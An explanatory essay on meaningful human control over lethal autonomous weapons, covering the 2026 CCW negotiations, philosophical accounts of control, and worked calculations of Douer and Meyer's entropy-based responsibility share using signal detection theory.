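At the group's last session, the chair proposed changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". The automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that delegates cared a great deal about this change. Israel supported it because the old order could suggest ongoing human control over the weapon's operation. In Israel's view, people can also exercise judgment when they design the system, set its operating limits and decide to activate it. Britain agreed and argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls a state may need. Human Rights Watch's statement *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) had instead urged states to attach "human" to both words. Bangladesh feared that the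 reference to indirect control would let human involvement become "merely remote or procedural".

Delegates also disagreed about a proposal that people should remain able to act on their judgment for as long as the system operates. This would have ruled out the bounded design, since nobody can reach the munition after launch. Singapore objected that the proposal was impossible to put into practice, citing air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. The Patriot crew had about a minute and could not check the computer's information, so Singapore is probably right that a duty to intervene would often achieve little there. This does not justify an army leaving such a system without tight limits on what it can fire at.

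The group adopted its report by consensus at a meeting officially dated Friday 4 September, which ran into the early hours of Saturday. As the chair later described it in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the report requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict, and it specifies how people exercise them. It also includes measures on risk reduction and accountability.

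The adopted description of a lethal autonomous weapon depends on what the system is "capable of" doing, and the chair stated on the record that what it was designed for is irrelevant. The description would therefore seem to cover the approval design if it had a switch that let it strike without human approval, as Patriot does. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari warns that a literal reading might even cover sensors and analysis software simply because they could pass a target to a weapon.

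States weakened the report to reach consensus. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version dropped references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The ICRC had called adequate predictability and reliability essential to making human control meaningful. They matter most in the bounded design, where nobody can correct the weapon after launch and the commander has to foresee what it will do. According to the chair, the report still requires that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect, which may cover part of what the dropped terms would have.

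A provision against manufacturing or transferring unlawful autonomous weapons had already been removed. In the United Nations transcript of the Thursday session, the chair explained that some states could not accept "shall" because it is treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties they already had.

### What the Review Conference decided

JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that on 21 November the CCW's Review Conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and postponed deciding whether it will be binding. Campaigners had hoped the conference would turn the report into a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument, but opposition from the United States and Russia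 was enough to prevent it. The conference's Swiss president called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted it and repeated its call for rules that preserve meaningful human control.

At the end of 2026, no treaty specifies what human control over autonomous weapons requires. An engineer designing such a weapon has to rely on the general law of war, her own country's policy and a report whose legal status is unsettled.

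### Tracking and tracing

Diplomats have mostly argued about which words to use. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to work out what control is in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In this theory, a person controls an action if the process that leads to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. A compulsive thief who would steal whatever the reasons against it lacks this kind of control.

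Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for meaningful human control over a whole system, which includes the machine and the people around it. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. The tracing condition requires that its actions can be traced to at least one person who designed or uses it and who can understand its capabilities and possible effects. That person must also be able to understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. Because neither condition requires a person to approve each strike, people may have meaningful control over a machine that acts alone, and they may lack it even when they approve every strike.

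If a family of refugees stops its car beside the tank, that is a strong reason not to strike, and the munition system meets the tracking condition only if it would then hold back. In the approval design, the close-up shows little besides the tank, so the operator would approve the strike whether or not the family was there, and tracking fails. A wider picture and two minutes to look at it could fix this without changing who approves what.

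The veto design has the same defect, and it also lets the munition strike if the operator is looking at another screen, whereas in the approval design her inattention would have saved the family. In the bounded design, the software recognises tanks but not refugees, so after launch it does not respond to refugees at all. The design could arguably still pass if the commander chose a place where refugees are very unlikely to appear, like a stretch of desert that soldiers have watched all day. The system as a whole would already have responded to the reason for not striking when the commander chose the area, and the 30-minute limit leaves little time for the facts to change.

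The tracing condition separates the designs less well. An operator may not know how often the software mistakes a tractor for a tank, but the condition is met as long as one person understands the system, and that person could be the commander or an engineer in a distant office. The condition is more useful after an accident, because it directs attention to whoever was able to understand the system, who may not be the person nearest to it. This gives some protection against Elish's moral crumple zone.

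An engineer could test designs against the tracking condition by putting a refugee family into some of a thousand simulated scenes and counting how often each design holds fire. She would still have to decide which reasons to include, because the commander, the family and the enemy crew have different ones, and the definition covers the "relevant" reasons without ranking them. In a later paper on automated driving, Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2020) order reasons from immediate intentions to more general plans and values, which helps to describe a conflict between them but does not settle it. There is also no set limit on how many scenes a design may get wrong.

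The table applies each definition to the three designs as described above.

| Definition | Approval design | Veto design | Bounded design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 (2013) | Probably forbidden for lack of information, unless the launch is the attack | Forbidden, unless the launch is the attack | Forbidden, unless the launch is the attack |
| Directive 3000.09 | Allowed | Allowed if senior reviewers agree | Allowed if senior reviewers agree |
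| "Good faith human judgement and care" | Allowed if the operator takes care | Allowed if the operator takes care | Allowed if the commander takes care |
| UN draft of December 2025 | Outside its scope | Undecided until the army sets limits | Allowed, if the limits are tight enough |
| Red Cross | Outside its proposed rules | Undecided against tanks, forbidden against people | Allowed against tanks if the limits are tight enough, forbidden against people |
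| Tracking and tracing | Fails tracking | Fails tracking more often | Undecided, depending on the area and the commander's understanding |

### Whether "meaningful" is too vague

Few cells in the table give an engineer a plain answer. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof wrote in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016) that the phrase had caught on quickly even though nobody knew what it meant in practice. One engineer could build the approval design and another the bounded design, each believing that theirs gave people meaningful control, and the phrase alone would not show which of them was wrong. This objection to the wording is separate from the complaint that people in compliant designs have little influence, which could be true even if the rule were precise.

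Defenders of the phrase "meaningful human control" can point out that many laws use open standards. Drivers must take reasonable care, for example, but no statute specifies the right speed for all conditions. Courts have decided so many cases that drivers and insurers mostly know what the standard requires, and a detailed rule written in advance would have missed many of the situations that came up. "Meaningful" could gain a clearer meaning in the same way, through legal reviews of weapons, military manuals and accident investigations.

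The comparison with reasonable care is fair but limited, because that standard became clear through lawsuits by injured people and courts' published reasons. States review their own weapons and rarely publish the results. The UN draft only encourages them to exchange their review practices, with exceptions for national security and commercial secrets. Practice may clarify the standard within one army, where reviewers can compare each new weapon with the last. This will happen much more slowly between armies, and engineers need to know what the standard requires before there are cases to clarify it.

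Negotiations have added more detail to the idea of meaningful human control than practice has. In 2013 Article 36 proposed the phrase and three general elements. By the end of 2025 the drafts listed limits on target type, duration, area and number of engagements, and the ICRC's delegate said that such measures already reflect how armed forces use weapons. For engineers, this is progress, but not all of it is secure. In the September talks, the ICRC and several states had to ask the chair to restore the limit on the number of engagements.

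Another defence of vagueness is that it made agreement possible. Crootof herself saw this advantage, and the talks partly bear it out. In September, six months after the United States had refused the words "human control", states that disagree about nearly everything else adopted a common text. But the text used different wording, and they did not agree on what it means. According to the United Nations transcript of the last day, Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. The following week, Russia told the preparatory meeting for the Review Conference that states should decide for themselves how to exercise control, while Austria wanted legal clarity in place of "a myriad of national approaches". Such an agreement keeps negotiations going, which has some value, but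 it can't help anyone choose between the approval design and the bounded design, because the states that adopted it would choose differently from one another.

The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini give the most constructive reply in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021). The term is vague partly because people want control for different purposes, as the philosopher Jovana Davidovic has also argued. Amoroso and Tamburrini name three roles for a person: a fail-safe who stops the weapon from attacking the wrong targets, someone a court can hold accountable, and a moral agent who makes the decisions that affect people's lives. They accept the American point that no single level of control suits every case, and argue that the rules should therefore be graded.

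The proposal uses a scale developed by the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At the strictest level, a person deliberates about a specific target before starting any attack. At the second, a person chooses from a list of targets that the computer provides. At the third, the computer selects a target and a person must approve it. At the fourth, a person has a limited time to veto the computer's choice, and at the fifth, the computer attacks without human involvement. The stricter levels would apply by default, because nobody can be sure how an autonomous weapon will behave in a new situation. States could allow a lower level only for uses listed in an international agreement, and only if they were satisfied that it still served all three purposes of human control. The obvious candidate is missile defence against incoming rockets.

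Under this scheme, the engineer may not build the veto design or the bounded design unless states have agreed an exception. The approval design probably needs an exception too, since it is only in the middle of the scale. The scheme clearly improves on "appropriate" because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants less human control. However, the list of exceptions needs the kind of international agreement that the Review Conference has just failed to authorise, although a single country could adopt the scheme for its own weapons reviews. The scale also grades designs by what a person has to do before a strike, so it ranks an operator with ten seconds and a close-up image above a commander who has spent a day making sure that the area holds nothing but tanks. The fail-safe purpose should count against that operator, since she could hardly notice a mistake, but to apply it a reviewer would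 have to find out how much difference her approval makes.

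## How the responsibility share is defined

Douer and Meyer measure the operator's share of responsibility by how much uncertainty about the system's action remains once one knows everything the aid did. Suppose someone has a complete record of what the aid did in a thousand cases and uses it to guess the system's action in each. If the guesses are always right, the operator added nothing that was not already in the record, and if the record doesn't help at all, the actions depended entirely on her.

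### Entropy

Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain the value of a variable is. Claude Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, used it to work out how much information a communication line can carry. It depends only on how probable the possible values are. A value with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits when it occurs, which one can think of as its surprise. That is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2, 2 bits for 1/4, and nothing for a certainty. Entropy is the average surprise:

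H(X) = the sum, over all values x of X, of p(x) × log₂(1/p(x))

A fair coin has an entropy of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 bit. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, heads carries only 0.15 bits of surprise and tails carries 3.32, so its entropy is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits. Recording 1,000 tosses of the fair coin takes 1,000 binary digits, but a good code needs only about 470 for the biased coin because it can describe long runs of heads briefly.

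Shannon proved that, apart from the choice of unit, only the entropy formula has three properties one would want from a measure of uncertainty. For example, the total uncertainty must stay the same if someone splits one choice into two successive ones. But he thought the real justification for his definitions was in their implications, and the implications he proved concern storing and sending messages. They don't show that bits are the right unit for responsibility, so using entropy to measure responsibility needs its own justification.

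Conditional entropy, written H(X | Y), is the uncertainty that remains about X once Y is known. It is the average of the entropy of X for each value of Y, weighted by how often that value occurs. For example, if half the coins in a box are fair and half have two heads, a coin drawn at random lands heads 75% of the time, so the toss has an entropy of 0.81 bits. If each coin has a label showing which kind it is, the uncertainty is 1 bit for the fair coins and 0 for the others. The average is 0.5 bits, so the label removes 0.31 bits. Knowing a second variable never increases the average uncertainty, and leaves it unchanged only if the two variables are independent.

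### The person, the aid and the action

Douer and Meyer build their model on the four functions that Parasuraman and colleagues described. They combine these with an idea from the systems theorist Roger Conant, who treated each variable in a system as a source of messages to the others. Entropy can then measure how closely the variables are connected.

In the model, the environment can be in one of several states, such as "hostile missile" or "friendly aircraft". Each state has measurable features, like speed and flight path, but these overlap between states, so a measurement leaves some doubt about the true state. Y stands for the aid's variables and X for the person's, with one set for each function. Z is the action the whole system carries out.

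| Function | Aid | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Y₁ to Yₘ, its reading of each feature | X₁ to Xₘ |
| Analysing it | Yₐ, a probability for each state | Xₐ |
| Choosing an action | Yₛ | Xₛ |
| Carrying it out | Z | Z |

Z depends on what the aid and the person chose and on how the design combines their choices. In some systems, the person's choice always prevails. In a car with automatic emergency braking, the aid's choice can replace the driver's. Z records only what the system did, so it has the same value whether a Patriot battery fires at a missile or a Tornado jet.

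Douer and Meyer define the responsibility share as

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁, …, Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

The responsibility share is the uncertainty about the action that remains once one knows the aid's readings, analysis and choice, divided by the total uncertainty about the action. The result is a number from 0 to 1, so a system with two possible actions can be compared with one that has twenty.

The formula becomes simpler if the aid only gives advice and the person always decides. The action is then the person's decision, so X can replace Z, and a single variable Y can stand for the aid's advice. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, use this version for aids that sort cases into two categories:

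Resp(X) = H(X | Y) / H(X)

Douer and Meyer treat the simple version as equal to the full one for such systems, but the simple version can give a higher number because it leaves out the aid's raw readings. Suppose a scanner sounds an alarm whenever its reading passes a threshold. A reading far above the threshold means there is probably something to find, so an operator with her own evidence will agree with those alarms more often. Someone who knew the readings could therefore predict her decisions better than someone who knew only whether the alarm had sounded, so including the readings leaves less uncertainty to attribute to her.

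### A calculation by hand

In a hypothetical parcel depot, an automated aid recommends that the operator open half of the parcels and let the other half pass. She follows 90% of the recommendations and goes against the other 10% at random, regardless of which action the aid recommended. The table shows how often each combination of recommendation and action occurs.

| | She opens it | She lets it pass | Total |
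|---|---|---|---|
| Aid recommends opening | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Aid recommends letting it pass | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

She opens half of all parcels, so without the aid's record her decisions are as uncertain as a fair coin toss, and H(X) is 1 bit. She follows the aid's recommendation with probability 0.45/0.50, or 90%, whether it recommends opening the parcel or letting it pass. Each row is therefore as uncertain as the 90/10 coin, and H(X | Y) is 0.5 × 0.47 + 0.5 × 0.47 = 0.47 bits. Her responsibility share is 0.47/1, or 0.47.

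The same answer comes from the entropy of the four combinations taken together, which is 1.47 bits. Subtracting the aid's own entropy, H(Y), which is 1 bit, leaves 0.47 bits. The 2019 paper misprints this formula and subtracts H(X) instead. The result is the same for the parcels, because H(X) and H(Y) are both 1 bit, but the misprinted formula gives a wrong answer whenever the two differ.

### Why 10% of decisions is 47% of the uncertainty

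Someone who changes one decision in ten has a responsibility share of almost half, which seems odd. Shannon dealt with the same puzzle in telecommunications. A line that carries 1,000 binary digits a second and garbles 1% of them at random delivers 919 bits of information a second rather than 990, because the receiver doesn't know which digits are wrong, and locating them takes 81 bits a second.

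The same is true of the parcel operator's overrides. Someone who has the aid's recommendations for 1,000 parcels knows that she departed from about 100 of them, but not which 100. Identifying them takes about 470 bits, compared with 1,000 bits to record all her decisions without the aid's recommendations.

It also helps to see what happens at the other end of the scale. An operator who ignored the aid and opened half the parcels at random would still agree with it half the time by chance. Her override rate would be only 50%, yet the aid's record would be useless for predicting her decisions and her share would be 1. For an aid that makes each recommendation half the time, and an operator who overrides both equally often, the shares are:

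| Override rate | Responsibility share |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 5% | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 20% | 0.72 |
| 50% | 1 |

The share rises fastest with the first few overrides, and it can rise even faster if one of the actions is rare. The bank clerk who confirmed 99 out of 100 recommendations had 10 recommendations to refuse a loan, and her only override was to lend to one of those applicants. Because she nearly always lends, the total uncertainty about her decisions is just 0.44 bits. Knowing the recommendations reduces it to 0.047 bits, so her share is 0.11, compared with 0.08 for a parcel operator who overrides equally rarely. The hurried clerk and the careful one have the same share, because the simple formula uses only the recommendations and the decisions.

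A share of 0.47 therefore means that 47% of the uncertainty about what the operator does remains once the aid's record is known. It is not the percentage of decisions or mistakes that were hers.

### Zero and one

The share is 0 if the aid's variables completely determine the action, and 1 if the action is independent of them. It is undefined if the system always takes the same action, because there is then no uncertainty to divide.

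Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, calculated a responsibility share of zero for a real job at a cheese factory in Israel. Each of the factory's 30 milk containers has a sensor that alerts the control room when the container is empty, and the operator then presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a faulty sensor reports that a container is empty when it still holds milk. Correct alerts are so much more common that they make up 99.975% of all alerts. The operators estimated that about 90% of the time they could tell for themselves whether a container was empty, for instance by remembering when they had last filled it.

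Suppose an alert arrives and the operator thinks there is milk in the container. The chance that it is empty is still 99.8%. Flushing a container that holds milk costs 5,040 shekels on average, and leaving the control room to check an empty one costs 750. The expected cost is therefore about 11 shekels for flushing and about 748 for checking. The operator does best by obeying every alert, so H(X | Y) and the responsibility share are both 0.

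This result describes an ideal operator. A worker who sometimes climbed up to look inside would have a share above zero, but would cost the factory money on average. A higher share is therefore not necessarily better. The formula does not include costs or mistakes, which affect the share only through what the operator decides to do.

### Theil's uncertainty coefficient

Statisticians had a very similar measure long before Douer and Meyer. Theil's uncertainty coefficient, named after the econometrician Henri Theil, is the fraction of the uncertainty about one variable that disappears once one knows another:

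U(X | Y) = (H(X) − H(X | Y)) / H(X)

In the simple case, the responsibility share is exactly 1 minus this coefficient. For the parcel operator, the recommendations account for 0.53 of the uncertainty about the decision, so the share is 0.47. Standard software can calculate the coefficient from a table of recommendations and decisions. Signorell's *Uncertainty Coefficient* documents a function for this in the statistics language R. By default, the function treats the two variables symmetrically, so the user has to change that setting to measure the uncertainty about the decision.

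Douer and Meyer point out that their measure covers a whole system with many variables, while Theil's describes the association between two. This difference applies to their full formula but not to the simple one. Theil's coefficient would be the same even if the two variables had no causal connection. Douer and Meyer can call their number causal responsibility because, in their model, only the person could have produced whatever the aid does not account for.

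One could also start from the person and measure how much of the output she explains. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) does this for text written with an AI model, dividing the information that the human input and the output share by the total information in the output. This approach would be useless for the parcel operator if one took her decision as the input. The action is always her decision, so she would explain all of it, even if she copied every recommendation. A rule that only requires a human in the loop has the same weakness. Douer and Meyer avoid it by starting from the aid. The drawback is that their method attributes to the aid whatever the person and the aid have in common, even when she would have reached the same conclusion alone. For this reason they call the share a measure of the person's unique contribution.

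### An average over future cases

Douer and Meyer intended the share to help designers, who have to choose a system before anyone has used it. The share is therefore prospective, an average over the cases the system will meet. A designer can calculate it for a system that has not been built if she can estimate the probabilities, for example from how well the aid and the operator each tell two kinds of case apart (their detection sensitivity).

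Douer and Meyer contrast this with a model by Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, which assigns responsibility for one known outcome. A person's responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes to the situation that would have made their action decisive. If three people vote 2–1, each member of the majority was decisive and has a responsibility of 1. If they vote 3–0, one other vote would have to change first, so each has a responsibility of 1/2. Douer and Meyer think the model is of limited use for designing automation because it needs a known set of actions and doesn't account for chance.

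*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) shows that the formula for the responsibility share can be applied to past events if there is a record of many similar cases, but cannot be applied to a single event. The formula uses entropy, which is calculated from how often each value of a variable occurs, and a single event gives only one value for each variable.

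For single events they propose two other measures. The first compares the person's best judgement, given all the evidence, with the judgements she would have reached from the aid's output alone and from her own evidence alone. In their example, the chance that something is wrong is 72% based on the aid's alarm alone, 1% based on the person's own observation, and 8% based on both. The combined judgement is much closer to hers, and her share of it is 79%. The second measure is how reasonable her action was. Given the costs in the example, ignoring the alarm was entirely reasonable, even though the alarm turned out to be right. These measures suit an accident inquiry better than the responsibility share does. For the Patriot crew, who had almost no evidence of their own, the first measure would probably be close to zero.

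### What the measure assumes

The first assumption is that behaviour is stable. The probabilities must not change over time (the process is "stationary"), and one long record must represent how the system behaves in general (it is "ergodic"). Suppose the parcel operator overrides the aid 20% of the time in her first month and never after that. Over two months her override rate is 10%, which gives a share of 0.47, but her share was 0.72 in the first month and 0 in the second, and only the second figure is a guide to what the depot can expect next. Douer and Meyer suggest recalculating the share at intervals to see whether it becomes stable, and using only stable periods. This is practical in a parcel depot but much less so for a learning system that its supplier keeps updating.

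The formula also requires known probabilities, from either the system's properties or long observation. These are hard to get for rare events such as missile launches, where even a large army may have only a few cases. Douer and Meyer recommend trying a range of values to see how much the answer changes. If the parcel operator's override rate could be anywhere from 5% to 15%, her share could be anywhere from 0.29 to 0.61. That range is enough to show that she does more than approve the system's output, but it is too wide to help choose between two designs whose shares are 0.4 and 0.5.

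The model also ignores time. An operator who has ten seconds and one who has ten minutes get the same share if their decisions follow the same probabilities. A designer can account for time pressure only if she already knows how it changes those probabilities, because the model doesn't predict that. For the same reason, Douer and Meyer find that the share can be the same whether a person is in the loop or on the loop. The approval and veto versions of the loitering munition have the same variables, and they are equivalent in the model as long as the operator always chooses in time. If she doesn't respond because she is looking at another screen, the approval version holds fire and the veto version strikes.

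Finally, Douer and Meyer assume that the person is the only source of unexplained noise in the system, so whatever the aid doesn't account for counts as the person's contribution. Suppose the parcel operator follows every recommendation, but a faulty conveyor sends one parcel in ten the wrong way at random. Calculating the share from where the parcels ended up would give her 0.47, even though she contributed nothing. Recording her decisions too would reveal the fault, because they would match the recommendations perfectly. It would not separate her considered decisions from slips of the finger, which count just as much towards her share.

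## A worked calculation for an operator with a classifying aid

To calculate a responsibility share for a system that does not exist yet, a designer has to predict how often the operator will go against the aid. Douer and Meyer do this with signal detection theory, a standard account of how people and instruments choose between two possibilities when the evidence is unreliable. According to Landy's *Signal Detection Theory*, researchers apply it to baggage screeners, radiologists and diagnostic tests. The calculation needs four inputs: how common the cases of interest are, how serious mistakes are, and how well the operator and the aid each tell the two kinds of case apart.

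### Two overlapping curves

Suppose a factory operator has to reject defective items and accept sound ones. Defective items tend to be longer, but some sound items are long too. If she plotted the lengths of many items, the sound ones would form a bell curve and the defective ones would form another further to the right, partly overlapping the first. In the theory, a defect is the "signal" and a sound item is "noise". The evidence can also combine several cues. In Landy's example, someone on a foggy night hears what may be footsteps, sees a faint outline, and forms one impression of how likely it is that a person is there.

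Detection sensitivity, or d', is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. At a d' of 0 the curves coincide and the evidence doesn't help tell the two kinds of item apart. Someone with a d' of 1 who draws the line halfway between the centres judges 69% of each kind correctly, and someone with a d' of 2.3 who does the same judges 87%.

Researchers can calculate an operator's d' from her hit rate, the share of signals she catches, and her false alarm rate, the share of noise cases she wrongly calls signals. In Landy's example, a person catches 47 of 60 signals and raises 21 false alarms in 60 noise cases, which gives a d' of about 1.17. The hit rate alone isn't enough because it can fall for two reasons. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) make this point in *Beyond detection rate* about people who watch for rare events and catch fewer of them as time passes.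 If their sensitivity has fallen, their false alarms should go up, but if they have started to demand stronger evidence, their false alarms should go down.

### Where to draw the line

The response criterion is the strength of evidence at which someone switches from one answer to the other. Where it should be set depends on how common signals are and how bad each mistake is. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) uses the example of a commuter who looks at the sky each morning to decide whether to cycle or drive. If rainy and dry days are equally common and both mistakes are equally bad, the commuter should drive whenever rain looks more likely than not. In a drier climate, the sky should be darker before the commuter chooses to drive, while someone who hates getting wet should drive under lighter cloud.

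The exact rule follows from comparing expected payoffs. If an item is defective, rejecting it instead of accepting it gains the operator the difference between the payoff for a hit and the payoff for a miss. If the item is sound, rejecting it loses her the difference between the payoff for a correct acceptance and the payoff for a false alarm. She should therefore reject an item when its length is at least β times as likely for a defective item as for a sound one, where

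β = (probability of noise / probability of signal) × (payoff for correct acceptance − payoff for false alarm) / (payoff for hit − payoff for miss)

The corresponding cutoff is a point on the evidence scale. Measured from halfway between the two curves, it is

c = ln β / d'

This calculation uses numbers that Douer and Meyer later tested on people in a laboratory. In their factory, 40% of items are defective. The operator gets 1 point for a correct decision, loses 1 for rejecting a sound item, and loses 2 for accepting a defective one. This gives β = (0.6/0.4) × (2/3) = 1. Sound items are more common, which is a reason to demand more evidence before rejecting an item, but misses lose more points than false alarms, and here the two effects cancel out. An operator without an aid should therefore put her cutoff exactly halfway between the curves.

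The effects of a target's rarity and the seriousness of a miss seldom cancel out in practice. Landy points out that an airport screener almost never sees a bomb, which favours a strict criterion, but missing one could be disastrous, which favours a lenient one. People are poor at finding the best criterion when one kind of case is much more common than the other.

### Why the operator needs two cutoffs

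An aid that classifies each item changes the first part of the formula. When the aid classifies an item as defective, the chance that it is defective rises from 40% to a much higher figure. The operator should then need less evidence of her own to reject the item than she would without the aid, and more if the aid classifies it as sound. A rational operator therefore uses a separate cutoff for each classification.

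Engineers usually credit this idea to Robinson and Sorkin (1985). In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) call Robinson and Sorkin's contingent criterion model the most common account of how people use yes-or-no aids. They also describe a much simpler strategy, in which the operator always follows the aid if it is more sensitive than she is and ignores it otherwise. An operator who followed this rule with a more sensitive aid would have a responsibility share of 0. With two cutoffs she keeps some share, because very strong evidence of her own can still outweigh the aid's answer.

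The gap between the cutoffs measures how much weight she gives the aid. The gap is zero if she ignores the aid, and if she trusts it completely, the gap is so wide that no item could lead her to overrule it.

The model assumes that the operator knows the aid's overall accuracy. She does not have to know when the aid is wrong, and usually she can't. The model also assumes that her errors are unrelated to the aid's, for example because she looks at an item's length while the aid measures something else.

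### The calculation

The aid in this example has a d' of 2.3 and uses the same payoffs as the operator, so its cutoff is also halfway between its curves. It catches 87.5% of defective items and raises a false alarm on 12.5% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 items, it flags 350 of the 400 defective ones and 75 of the 600 sound ones. Of the 425 items it flags, 82% are defective, and of the 575 it passes, 91% are sound.

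The operator has a d' of only 1. After a flag, the ratio of sound to defective items is 75 to 350, so her β is 0.214 × 2/3, or about 0.143. Her cutoff is ln β / d', which is −1.95. After a pass, the ratio is 525 to 50, her β is 7, and her cutoff is +1.95.

Both cutoffs are far out in the tails, since her curve for sound items is centred at −0.5 and her curve for defective items at +0.5. Once the aid has flagged an item, she should accept it only if it looks more clearly sound than about 93% of sound items do. Her evidence is rarely that strong, as the table shows.

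| Aid's answer and true state | Items per 1,000 | How often she overrides | Overrides per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, defective | 350 | 0.7% | 2.5 |
| Flagged, sound | 75 | 7.4% | 5.6 |
| Passed, defective | 50 | 7.4% | 3.7 |
| Passed, sound | 525 | 0.7% | 3.8 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1.6% | 15.6 |

The share depends on the aid's answers and her actions, not on which items were really defective, so the next step is to combine the rows for each answer.

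| | She rejects the item | She accepts the item | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid flags it | 0.417 | 0.008 | 0.425 |
| Aid passes it | 0.008 | 0.567 | 0.575 |
| Total | 0.424 | 0.576 | 1.000 |

The operator overrides 1.9% of the aid's flags, so the uncertainty about her decision after a flag is 0.136 bits. She overrides 1.3% of passes, which leaves 0.101 bits. The aid flags 42.5% of items and passes 57.5%, so H(X | Y), the weighted average of the two uncertainties, is 0.425 × 0.136 + 0.575 × 0.101, or about 0.116 bits. She rejects 42.4% of all items, so H(X), the uncertainty about her decisions without the aid's record, is about 0.983 bits. Her responsibility share is 0.116/0.983, or 12%.

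This operator makes every final decision and uses her own evidence as well as possible, yet she departs from the aid in only about 16 of 1,000 cases. She is right in nine of them and wrong in six. Together they decide 87.8% of cases correctly, compared with 87.5% for the aid alone. She adds about 7 points per 1,000 cases to the 700 the aid would earn alone. This fits the general conclusion of *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) that a person and an aid together often do little better than the better of the two alone.

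Part of the reason is that the aid gives only a yes or a no. The aid alone has a sensitivity (d') of 2.3, and the formulas in *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to a recent experimental paper, give 2.33 for the operator and aid together. If the aid showed her its actual reading, so that she could distinguish a borderline flag from an obvious one, their best possible d' would be the square root of 1² + 2.3², or about 2.51, and they would get 89.5% of items right. Showing the reading would improve results several times as much as adding her to a yes-or-no aid does.

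The same method gives quite different answers for other combinations of operator and aid. The rows below all use the factory's payoffs and its 40% defect rate.

| Operator's d' | Aid's d' | Override rate | Responsibility share | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 1.6% | 12% | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 18% | 69% | 74% |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 10% | 47% | 93% |
| 2.3 | 1 | 29% | 87% | 89% |

The operators with the 12% and 87% shares work in about equally accurate systems. In each system, either the human or the aid is good at the task, but not both, and the operator's share mainly reflects which one it is.

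### If she moves her cutoffs too little

The 12% share applies to a perfectly rational operator, and it is sensitive to that assumption. Landy reports that when the odds or payoffs change, people typically move their criterion in the right direction but not far enough. Suppose the operator in the example moved each cutoff only half as far, to −0.97 and +0.97. Her override rate would rise from 1.6% to about 10%, and her share from 12% to 48%. The pair would get about 85% of items right, fewer than the aid would alone.

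Meyer and Kuchar also warn that adding a person to a highly sensitive system can lower its performance if the person gives the aid the wrong weight. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) gives reason to expect this problem where the aid is best. It tested 127 people with and without a diagnostic aid, and they fell furthest short of the optimal strategy when the aid was most reliable and when their own task was hardest. Both conditions lower the share a rational operator would have. A designer who calculates a share of 12% should therefore treat it as a prediction for operators who use the aid well, and expect that real operators may have a higher share because they use it poorly.

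### A weapon operator

Douer and Meyer first applied the method to a simplified autonomous weapon that finds objects, classifies each as a target or as noise, and involves an operator before it attacks. Noise is anything that resembles a target but should not be attacked, such as a civilian vehicle. The weapon never overlooks an object, so the only uncertainty is whether each object is a target. Targets make up 20% of the objects, and the payoffs have the same 2/3 ratio as in the factory. Because targets are rarer than defects were, the best criterion is stricter, with β equal to (0.8/0.2) × (2/3), or about 2.7.

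Making targets rarer hardly affects the share. For the same pair as before, an aid with a d' of 2.3 and an operator with a d' of 1, the share is about 11% instead of 12%. The operator overrides about 1.2% of the aid's classifications. Most of these overrides stop an attack the aid recommended, but in roughly 3 cases per 1,000 she attacks something the aid classified as noise, which the model permits.

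Douer and Meyer then varied both sensitivities between 0.6 and 3. The share falls as the aid gets better and rises as the operator gets better. When the two have the same preferences, what matters most is the ratio between their sensitivities:

| Sensitivity of the aid compared with the operator | Responsibility share |
|---|---|
| Less than a third | Close to 100% |
| Equal, both low | 60–80% |
| Equal, both high | 40–60% |
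| More than twice | Below 20% |
| More than three times | Close to 0 |

The top row is their reading of the plotted values. The general limit they state for that end of the range contains an error, but the figures in the table do not depend on it.

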